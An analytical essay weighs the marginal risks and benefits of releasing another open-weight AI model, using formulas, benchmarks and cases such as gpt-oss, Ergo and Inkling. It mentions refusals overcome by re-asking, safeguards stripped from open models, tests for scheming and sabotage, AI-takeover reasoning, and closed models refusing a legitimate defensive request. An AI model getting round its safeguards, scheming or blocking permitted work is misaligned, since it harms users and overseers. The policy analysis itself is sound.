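# Do the benefits of releasing another open-weight AI model shrink as existing open models improve?

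## Open weights, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France, publish weights for some of their strongest models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. The debate over which approach is better goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2, partly for fear of spam and racist output. It published them nine months later, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk.

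Developers who publish weights today can argue that one more release adds little risk because a very similar model is usually available already. OpenAI could not make this argument in 2019. The natural reply is that one more release then adds little benefit either. Both claims compare the world with the release to the world without it, so they depend heavily on what would otherwise be available.

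### What publishing weights allows, and what it removes

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can replicate them. Few models meet this standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the full data recipe, so outsiders can use and alter these models but not rebuild them.

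Even so, people can do a lot with the weights alone. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. A company can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on its own data. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and study behaviour that a closed service would filter out, such as toxic speech in a simulation of human conversation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, trace uses like these to a few properties that closed models mostly lack: wider access, freer customisation and the ability to run the model locally.

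Most of the worry about open weights comes from the developer's inability to recall them or see what people do with them. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an account, patch a safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but someone who has the weights can often train the refusals away.

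Developers cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Fraudsters can therefore keep using it, but so can scientists who need it to reproduce their results. By contrast, closed developers regularly retire old models, and a scientist whose published result depended on one of them can no longer repeat the experiment.

Some monitoring remains possible because many people run open models through commercial hosts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers could work with those hosts to police use, though a determined abuser would go elsewhere. Very large models are also hard for most people to run themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which RedMonk considers impractical for local use. Only people who own or rent a large cluster of chips gain full control over a model of that size.

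### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if it goes ahead minus the expected harm at the baseline, which is the world without that release. The standard definition in this debate, from Kapoor and colleagues, is narrower. They count only deliberate misuse and measure it against closed models or older technology such as web search. Their usual example is that an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model has duplicated an existing risk.

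To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues would have an analyst work through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists already without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could build new defences, perhaps with the help of the same models.
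6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had made the world more dangerous, though that does not make them wrong. This helps to explain why people who had read the same literature disagreed so sharply about it.

These steps deal with harm. Marginal benefit takes the same form:

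marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm at the baseline

marginal benefit = expected good with the release − expected good at the same baseline

The six steps can be applied to benefits with little change. An analyst would name a use and a user, ask how well existing tools already serve that user, look for evidence that the new model serves them better, ask what others would build on it, and state the estimate's assumptions. People rarely do this. They usually list the benefits that open models in general offer over closed ones (innovation, science, transparency, competition), without estimating how much of these the next open model would provide.

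*Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), came closer to an even treatment. It considers marginal risks and marginal benefits together throughout but quantifies neither. The agency wrote that even with a perfect forecast of what models will be able to do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". It recommended that the government monitor the field and gather evidence before deciding on restrictions. The difficulty applies to both risks and benefits, which matters whenever someone presents the risk as measured and the benefit as obvious, or the reverse.

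### Three baselines

People in this debate use at least three baselines: a world with no AI models, a world with only closed models, and today's world, which has both closed and open models. The open baseline is the set of open-weight models already available when a developer considers a release.

The search for software flaws shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which AISI found to be the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at the time of testing. AISI tested it on 70 short exercises, ranging from tasks suited to a data analyst with no security training to tasks suited to someone with ten years in the field. AISI also tested whether it could break into simulated networks unaided. One requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

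Compared with a world with no AI, GLM-5.2 is an enormous change. On that network it kept pace with a leading closed model until about the eleventh step, then stalled. A full-length run cost an estimated $46. Both a low-skilled attacker and a small firm that wants to test its defences but cannot afford a specialist would gain a great deal from this.

The change is smaller and of a different kind when measured against closed models. On the short exercises GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been selling since February, so the release added no skill that a paying customer could not already get. GLM-5.2 was cheaper, at $6.12 a task against $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. It also freed users from the closed developer's rules, a freedom that attackers want and defenders sometimes need. RedMonk reports that when Hugging Face, the main site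 for sharing open models, was attacked, it tried to use leading closed models in its defense. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used a GLM model instead. How much an open release adds here depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe just because it is closed.

Much of the remaining difference also disappears when GLM-5.2 is compared with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was already available for download. On the short exercises, AISI rated V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than three months before Opus 4.6. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again. The run that cost $46 with GLM-5.2 cost $1.19 with V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 was clearly better on the simulated networks, though, so anyone who cares about long, unaided attacks would consider the gap between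 the two models larger than the short exercises suggest.

Each of these baselines is suited to a different question. A legislator considering a complete ban on open weights needs to compare the present situation with a world that has only closed models. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model needs to compare the effects of publishing it with the world as it stands, including whatever other developers would publish later anyway.

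The benefits and harms of a release have to be measured against the same baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would add 43 units of good and 31 of harm to a world with only closed models, but 5 units of good and 2 of harm to a world that already has open ones. A developer who weighs the 43 units of good against the 2 of harm makes release look much better than it would be in either world.

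### The open frontier in December 2026

How much a new release adds today depends on the open frontier, which is the highest capability found in any open-weight model. It also depends on how far the open frontier lies behind the closed frontier, which is the best that developers offer through their own services.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, in October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights in early November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build working cyberattacks from start to finish. Mistral has Large 4. The newest model is Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, which Amazon (2026) released on December 1 with comparisons of all four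 models, scored in percentages.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

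The best open models beat the closed ones on a common coding benchmark but are far behind on scientific work. The last column comes from tasks in Amazon's own businesses that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training, and the closed models again lead by a wide margin. Amazon has an interest in showing Ergo first among open models but not in showing it 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, so that part of the result deserves some trust.

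Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found the same thing in October when it rebuilt its general index to give 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the old version, against 58 for the leader, and Willison (2026) remarked in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. On the new version, the gap grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, which may explain some of the increase. But the firm also changed which tasks it included, and the gap was among the widest on a newly added science test, so private questions are probably only part of the explanation.

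Points on an index are hard to interpret, so several groups convert them into time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the leading open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. The method excludes unreleased closed models, so the true lag is probably longer.

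Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of task, measured in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

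Open models are closer behind closed ones than people estimated in 2024, when one group told NTIA that the lag was about a year and a half and another put it at six months to a year. But since Meta launched Llama 3.1 that year, the lag has moved between two and six months with no obvious direction. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind at its launch, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months for October 2025, slightly less than the estimate for 2026.

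The gap between open and closed models is less certain on cyber tasks. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, Barry had estimated for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the lag was six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The gap may have widened, because two closed models made unusually large jumps in April and AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match them. The two estimates could also differ because they used different tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall, whereas Epoch AI found a larger lag on cyber tasks than overall.

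All these figures compare open models with closed ones. A new open model's lead over earlier open models is a separate quantity, and it can be zero or negative. On the index that Raschka uses, Ergo scored 323, below the open-model record of 337 that Kimi K3.1 Pro had set four weeks earlier. On Amazon's held-out tasks, Ergo raised the best open-model score by almost seven points.

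## The symmetry argument, premise by premise

Amazon could have defended the release of Ergo by pointing to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already open and scored higher on a general index, and saying that one more such model adds little risk. The symmetry argument replies that, for the same reason, the release adds little benefit. It has four premises:

1. Anyone who weighs a release has to measure its risk and its benefit from the same baseline.
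2. People use the best model available for their purpose.
3. The existing open model is comparable to the new one, both for harmful purposes and for useful ones.
4. A release matters only through the capability it makes available.

If all four premises are true, the marginal risk and the marginal benefit are both small. Take a fraudster who writes phishing emails and a clinic that translates leaflets for its patients. Each can already download a model that does the job about as well as the new one would (premise 3), and each already uses it (premise 2). They can switch after the release, but the emails and leaflets will be much the same. Premise 4 rules out any other benefit or harm from the release, such as through lower prices. Premise 1 requires that if the developer counts the fraudster's existing model when estimating risk, it also counts the clinic's when estimating benefit.

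A developer who says that a release adds no risk already relies on premises 2 and 4 and on the half of premise 3 that concerns harmful purposes. The symmetry argument adds only the other half and a demand for consistency. So the developer cannot avoid the argument's conclusion just by showing that a premise is false. If premise 4 is false, for example, the release may do good through something other than capability, but it may also do harm the same way, and the claim of no added risk is then unsupported. To keep that claim and still reject the symmetry argument, the developer needs a premise that holds for harmful uses and fails for useful ones.

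### Who makes the argument

The symmetry argument has no standard statement, though several texts contain parts of it. The closest is NTIA's 2024 report, which counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions. First, open-weight models must produce more of it than closed models do. Second, they must produce more of it than smaller models and other technologies, such as search engines, do. Third, where the government is considering limits on future releases, those releases must produce more of it than the weights already in circulation do. The third condition is premise 1 with existing open models as the baseline. NTIA did not say that the benefits of another release shrink as open models improve, but anyone who accepts the third condition and finds a comparable open model has to draw that conclusion.

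The people who wrote to NTIA focused mostly on marginal risk. The agency reported general agreement with an analysis of marginal risks and benefits, and quoted seventeen submissions in support, but all seventeen passages mention only marginal risk. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) began by comparing open models with "the risks and benefits" of closed ones, then restated this as a question about marginal risk alone. Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, called for attention to marginal risks and benefits, but the example quoted in CDO Magazine's *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models* concerns only measuring risks.

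Guidance for developers has the same gap. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, advises developers to compare a new model with existing tools, because a model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. It also tells them to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefit, as premise 1 requires, but it gives a method only for assessing the risk. It lists four broad categories of benefit that open weights provide in general, and acknowledges that these cannot settle whether a developer should publish a particular model.

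### The formula

Let h* be the harmful capability that existing models already provide and u* the useful capability. Let h and u be the same quantities for the new model. R gives the total harm to expect when the best available model has a given harmful capability, and B gives the total good to expect at a given useful capability. Then:

marginal risk = R(max(h*, h)) − R(h*)

marginal benefit = B(max(u*, u)) − B(u*)

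The function "max" picks the larger of two numbers, so it expresses premise 2, that people use whichever model is better. The old model stays in the formula after the release because nobody can recall it. If the new model exceeds the old one in neither respect, max(h*, h) is h* and max(u*, u) is u*, so both differences are zero whatever the shapes of R and B.

Harmful and useful capability need separate symbols because they do not always rise together. In cybersecurity they usually do, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. In biology a developer can try to separate them by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which filtering made models much harder to retrain for harm without affecting their performance on unrelated tasks. A developer who succeeded could raise u without raising h.

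The estimate of h also depends on whether it includes fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want developers to count what a well-resourced person could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, which may be much more than the model will do as released. The same rule has to apply to h*, because people can fine-tune the old models too. It also has to apply to u and u*, because hospitals and software companies can fine-tune models as well. An analyst who fine-tunes only the new model will exaggerate its lead.

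Using a single number for each kind of capability is a simplification. To account for many purposes, the analyst would apply the formula to each one and add up the results. The total is then sure to be zero only if the new model is no better than the existing ones for any purpose. Ergo does not meet this condition, because it beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's held-out tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose that capability runs from 0 to 100, and that harm is R(h) = h²/50 and good is B(u) = 2u, measured in the same unit. With these functions, harm grows at an increasing rate as models improve, while good grows steadily. The functions are invented, and different ones would give different figures. If existing open models have h* = 50 and u* = 60, they already produce 50 units of harm and 120 of good.

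| New model | h | u | Marginal risk | Marginal benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker at both | 45 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better for useful work only | 50 | 66 | 0 | 12 | +12 |
| Better for harmful work only | 55 | 60 | 10.5 | 0 | −10.5 |
| Slightly better, mostly for useful work | 51 | 63 | 2.0 | 6 | +4.0 |
| Slightly better, mostly for harmful work | 52 | 61 | 4.1 | 2 | −2.1 |

The symmetry argument gives the right answer for the model that is weaker on both sides. It fails for the two models that improve on only one side, because premise 3 is then true for one side and false for the other.

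Uncertainty about a new model's capabilities can make its expected marginal risk and benefit positive even when the best guess for each is zero. Suppose a developer's best guess is that the new model's harmful capability equals that of existing models, at 50, but the true figure is equally likely to be 45 or 55. If it is 45, the release adds no risk. If it is 55, the release adds 10.5 units, so the expected marginal risk is 5.25. The lower figure doesn't offset the higher one because people who find the new model worse can keep using the old one. Similarly, if useful capability is equally likely to be 55 or 65, the expected marginal benefit is 5.

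So knowing that a new model is about as good as what exists does not justify setting either margin to zero, and developers often know no more than that. As NTIA pointed out, most research on capabilities uses models that have already been released. That research measures the baseline fairly well but can reveal little about what the next model will add.

### Counting from two baselines

A developer can also distort the formula's result by mixing baselines. Take the weaker model from the table, with h = 45 and u = 58. Compared with existing open models, it adds no good and no harm. Compared with a world without AI, it adds B(58) − B(0), or 116 units of good, and 40.5 units of harm. A developer could make this redundant release look very beneficial by taking the good from the second comparison and the harm from the first. Opponents of open weights can make the reverse mistake by counting all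 40.5 units of harm and none of the good.

Real comparisons of benefits and risks are messier than this. Databricks, a data and AI company, told NTIA that "the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks", which as worded compares total benefits with marginal risks. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) asked for a balanced look at "marginal risks versus their unique benefits", and Stanford HAI (2024) also paired marginal risks with unique benefits.

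The second pairing is more defensible than it looks. The unique benefits of open models are presumably those that closed models do not provide, and Stanford HAI measures risk from the same baseline as Kapoor and colleagues do in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In both texts, risk and benefit can therefore be measured against a world with only closed models. The same is probably true of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk where models are not capable enough to be dangerous. These comparisons are reasonable for deciding whether open weights should exist at all. It is a mistake, however, to weigh the same benefits against the risk that one more release adds when other models are already open.

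Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a popular argument that more than a hundred companies had backed in an open letter the month before. Supporters argue that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless, and that good people can use it to defend themselves. This is a coherent argument against a legal ban, which might take the models away from people who obey the law and leave them with people who do not. But it does not justify publishing one more model, because good people can download the existing models as easily as bad people can.

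### The reception of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described the added risk over existing open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) as minimal and wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release.

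OpenAI did not apply the same standard to the benefits. The main benefits in its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published the same day, are that people can run and customise AI on their own machines, keep sensitive data inside their own country, and get started on a small budget. Anyone who could download DeepSeek R1 or Qwen 3 already had most of these benefits.

Some of the other benefits remain even when compared with what existing open models offer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the models beat open models of similar size, and the smaller one could run on a device with 16 GB of memory. They were also American, which some buyers care about. OpenAI also wrote that the models "push the frontier of open-weight reasoning models". That claim is consistent with the reassuring answer about biology only if the models had passed the old open frontier in useful reasoning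 but stayed near it in dangerous biology.

Many developers doubted that the gpt-oss models were useful. VentureBeat described the early reaction as almost evenly split. One pseudonymous DeepSeek fan wrote "No new use cases created" and predicted that nobody would train good derivative models from gpt-oss. Teknium, a co-founder of the rival open-model developer Nous Research, called it "a legitimate nothing burger". Some evidence supported the doubters. Artificial Analysis rated the larger model the most intelligent American open model but placed it below DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen 3. On Aider's Polyglot test, the larger model scored 41.8%, compared with 59.1% for Kimi K2 and 56.9% for R1.

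A few people applied the same reasoning to harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes someone who thought gpt-oss had little use and also "poses next to zero risk because it just isn't very capable", which is a rough version of the symmetry argument. Mowshowitz came close to it too. He accepted that a model which matches an existing danger does not make things much worse, and he guessed that gpt-oss would have few uses worth celebrating.

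But Mowshowitz thought the release was a huge mistake rather than neutral, mainly because Chinese developers could train their own models on its outputs, a practice known as distillation, and learn from it how OpenAI trains models. He is therefore rejecting premise 4, since this harm comes from what rival developers learn. A developer should be careful about giving up that premise to defend the benefits of a release, because harms like this one would then count too.

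Other people thought gpt-oss was clearly an advance. The software developer Simon Willison called the release "really impressive" and praised its efficiency. A programmer known as Taelin found it smarter than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3, and thought it felt closer to o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, but much faster and cheaper. Part of the disagreement may have come from faulty setups. Håvard Ihle, who runs a machine-learning benchmark, got 35.5% from the larger model when a routing service chose the host by default and 40.2% with a different host. For similar reasons, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked people to hold off judging.

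OpenAI's critics could therefore be wrong about the model and still have found a weak point in the case for releasing it. That case depended on gpt-oss being little better than Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 at dangerous tasks, but better than them at something people wanted. A list of things that any open model can do is no evidence that gpt-oss was better at any of them.

### Why two small margins do not settle the matter

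Even if all four premises are true of a release, so that its risk and benefit are both small, it is still unclear whether the developer should go ahead. In the worked example, the two models that are slightly better at both kinds of work differ in this respect, since releasing one does more good than harm and releasing the other does more harm than good. To decide, a developer needs to know whether the benefit or the risk is larger, which the symmetry argument doesn't show.

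If the added risk and added benefit of a release are both zero, there is no risk-based objection to publishing the weights and no benefit-based reason to publish them, so something else has to decide, such as the cost of preparing the release. NTIA gave a related warning when it adopted the marginal approach, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

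Even when the marginal harms and benefits are large and measured from the same baseline, it can be hard to tell which are greater. Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt expects, with great uncertainty, about 100,000 more deaths a year than in a world where no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards, and puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Ordinary economic benefits would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% to offset this, and Greenblatt doubts they would.

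Greenblatt still thinks such releases are probably good on balance. Open weights help researchers outside AI companies study safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks this lowers the chance of an AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths. This judgment would probably change if companies and governments were already handling the later dangers well, and the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

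These figures compare having no such open model with having some. Once one developer has released a model of this kind, the next developer's decision no longer affects much of the expected loss of life or much of the help to safety research. The remaining net effect could be positive or negative, whatever the sign of the original total.

### Which premise each reply denies

Several replies concern the choice of baseline in premise 1. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which comparing each release only with the one before lets many small risks add up to a large one that nobody ever approved. Mowshowitz saw this in gpt-oss, which OpenAI released because it was better than existing open models but not much better, and wrote that the "process can then repeat". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* likewise calls OpenAI's approach "a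 moving target", noting that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with similarly capable models. Developers can also argue that the baseline should include whatever their rivals are about to publish.

Premise 2 is false if people stay with a familiar model or pick one because it fits their hardware. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models, notes that there is little empirical research on why users adopt particular open models.

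The usual objection to premise 3 is that a model may be a good substitute for some people but not others. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, writes that people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek because they come from China. Criminals are less likely to face such restrictions, so this objection applies more to the benefits of a new release than to its harms, which is the asymmetry a developer needs to answer the symmetry argument.

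Premise 4 faces the widest range of objections. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that a variety of models may guard against a single mode of thinking and reduce the concentration of power. OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss has a network effect, in which one developer's improvements help everyone else who uses the model. An extra model could also lower prices. A new model doesn't need to be more capable than the best existing one to provide these benefits, but cheaper and more varied models may also be useful to criminals.

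## When an existing open model is a real substitute

Developers usually cite benchmark scores to support premise 3, that a comparable open model already exists. A score measures how well a model did on certain tasks when someone with enough hardware and money ran it. But an existing model is comparable only if a particular user could use it instead for a particular purpose with little loss. Users differ in what they can run, what they can afford and what their rules allow, so two models with equal scores can be substitutes for one user and not for another.

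### What a benchmark score leaves out

Hardware is the most obvious obstacle. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access. A model is available once its weights are online, but it is accessible only to people with the equipment, money and skill to use it. The paper examines Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, the top-scoring open-weight models on a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. Each needed at least eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which cost about $200,000 for Llama and $256,000 for DeepSeek. A university lab without that much money had to rent hardware or use a smaller model.

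Hosted access to Llama was also much more expensive, at $16 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3. A company processing millions of documents would not have treated the two models as interchangeable. Costs like these can matter even to large companies. Uber said it had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026).

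Some models can't do a particular job, whatever their scores. Ergo accepts only text, and Amazon's download page lists English as the model's only language. A company whose software has to read screenshots needs a different model.

Licences rule out other uses. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model's terms, explains that most companies may use, alter and sell Ergo freely. But a company that offers it to others as a hosted service needs a separate contract with Amazon if its total revenue, including that of affiliated firms, exceeds $20 million in twelve months. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Anyone who builds such a product carries the risk alone, so a cautious public employer might choose another model.

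Published training data matters to a smaller group. *Open AI in the Wild* found that some people on the forum it studied wanted the data and code needed to rebuild a model, while others were happy with any release they could use. A model released with its training data would be valuable to a scientist who studies how that data shapes behaviour, even if the model scored far below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Finally, models differ in how easily people can adapt and run them. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, and methods that need less memory can reduce performance somewhat. When Ergo was released, it did not work with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

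For easy tasks, though, many models are good enough. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dheeraj Pandey, head of the business-software company DevRev, who says open models give "almost the same accuracy" on business tasks as the best closed ones. The result comes from DevRev's own benchmark, but it is plausible for work such as answering routine support questions. A more capable model adds little to such work, so a company would choose between models on cost, licence and convenience.

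### Different users, different baselines

The formula for marginal benefit used a single number, u*, for the useful capability that existing models provide. That number really differs from user to user. Let u*ᵢ be the best useful capability among the models that user i is able and permitted to use. If user i can also use the new model, then:

gain in capability for user i = max(u*ᵢ, u) − u*ᵢ

If user i can't use the new model, the gain is zero. The same formula applies to an attacker, with harmful capability in place of useful capability.

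Suppose the best open model is Chinese and scores 60, while the best model that a hospital's rules allow scores 45. A developer then releases a model that scores 58 and that the hospital can use. The new model scores below the best open model, so the original formula gives a marginal benefit of zero, but the hospital gains 13 points. An attacker who already uses the 60-point model gains nothing, provided that model is at least as good for attacks as the new one.

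Here, if the attacker ignores the restriction that the hospital obeys, premise 3 is true for the attacker but false for the hospital, so the release adds benefit without adding risk.

Some evidence suggests that attackers ignore such restrictions. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Licences don't seem to restrain people much either. Ergo's licence forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards, yet KIberblick reported one day after the release that versions with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face.

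The South Korean case also suggests that attackers don't always use the best model. GLM-5.3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had identified as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, had been out since August. Perhaps the attacker used whatever model came with a convenient tool. The models attackers use in practice may therefore be worse than the best open models, and a new model that is easier to use could still help them.

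Some law-abiding companies that try to avoid Chinese models use them without knowing it. As the House report points out, people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

### When equal capability adds risk

Hardware, cost and skill limit attackers as well as ordinary users. Suppose only one fraudster in twenty can afford to run the best open model, and the rest use something much weaker. A small model that matches the best one would give the other nineteen a better tool, even though it would not improve on the best open model. Small clinics and schools would gain in the same way, so the release would increase both risks and benefits.

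DeepSeek has already released several partial substitutes, which are small models trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Some of them can run on a personal computer. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, a model on someone's own machine is hard to monitor, so a smaller model can weaken oversight as well as lower costs.

Better interfaces can also spread harm without any gain in capability. The same paper describes apps that add a simple interface to existing image generators. The apps let people use generators they could not have set up alone. People have used them to make sexual images of others without consent, and both the users and the victims have included minors.

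A new model with weaker safeguards may also add risk, but how much depends on whether people have already stripped the safeguards from older models. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that someone can do this to GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That cost might deter an amateur but not an organised criminal group. Once somebody shares a stripped version, amateurs can use it without paying to strip it themselves, so a second unguarded model of the same capability adds little risk.

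This is less true when the developers of the older models filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker then has to teach those models what they never learned. A new model trained without such filtering could add considerable risk, even if it only matches the older models on general benchmarks.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

When Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, was deciding whether to publish the weights of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models, it mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published in July 2026, explains that it took this approach because neither model was among the most capable at the frontier.

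Its internal tests had three parts. The first tested whether the models could apply dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in realistic settings, as well as recall it. The second covered requests for harmful content and misuse of the models' ability to use tools. The third used harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, along with similar-looking harmless prompts, which help to show whether a model recognises harm or just refuses anything suspicious. In all three parts, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

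Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. The developer also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the model could do if someone retrained it.

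Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". Besides comparing capabilities, it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility could make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use.

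This is a better test than asking whether an existing model scores as high, because it accounts for a fraudster who in theory has a capable model but can't run it. The image and audio tests are relevant to the first of these attributes, and the fine-tuning study to customisation. Accessibility is harder to assess before a release, since it depends on who will run the model and what tools others will build for it.

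Thinking Machines makes a more general case for the benefits. It argues that strong open models let many people develop AI, and that without them expertise could become concentrated in a few labs. Other open models already provide much of this benefit. The company could make a more specific case using the attributes it examined as possible risks, because a model that is easier to customise or that understands speech is also more useful to ordinary users. It would then have to explain why these differences matter to those users but are too small to matter to attackers.

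### American companies and Chinese models

Developers in the United States now mention country of origin more than any other attribute when they explain why another open model is worth having. The most detailed evidence on how much origin matters to American companies is the House report, which the Republican chairs of the two committees released on November 20, 2026. The chairs studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

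Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor all use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and that one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The House chairs attribute the wider adoption of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. They found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demanded.

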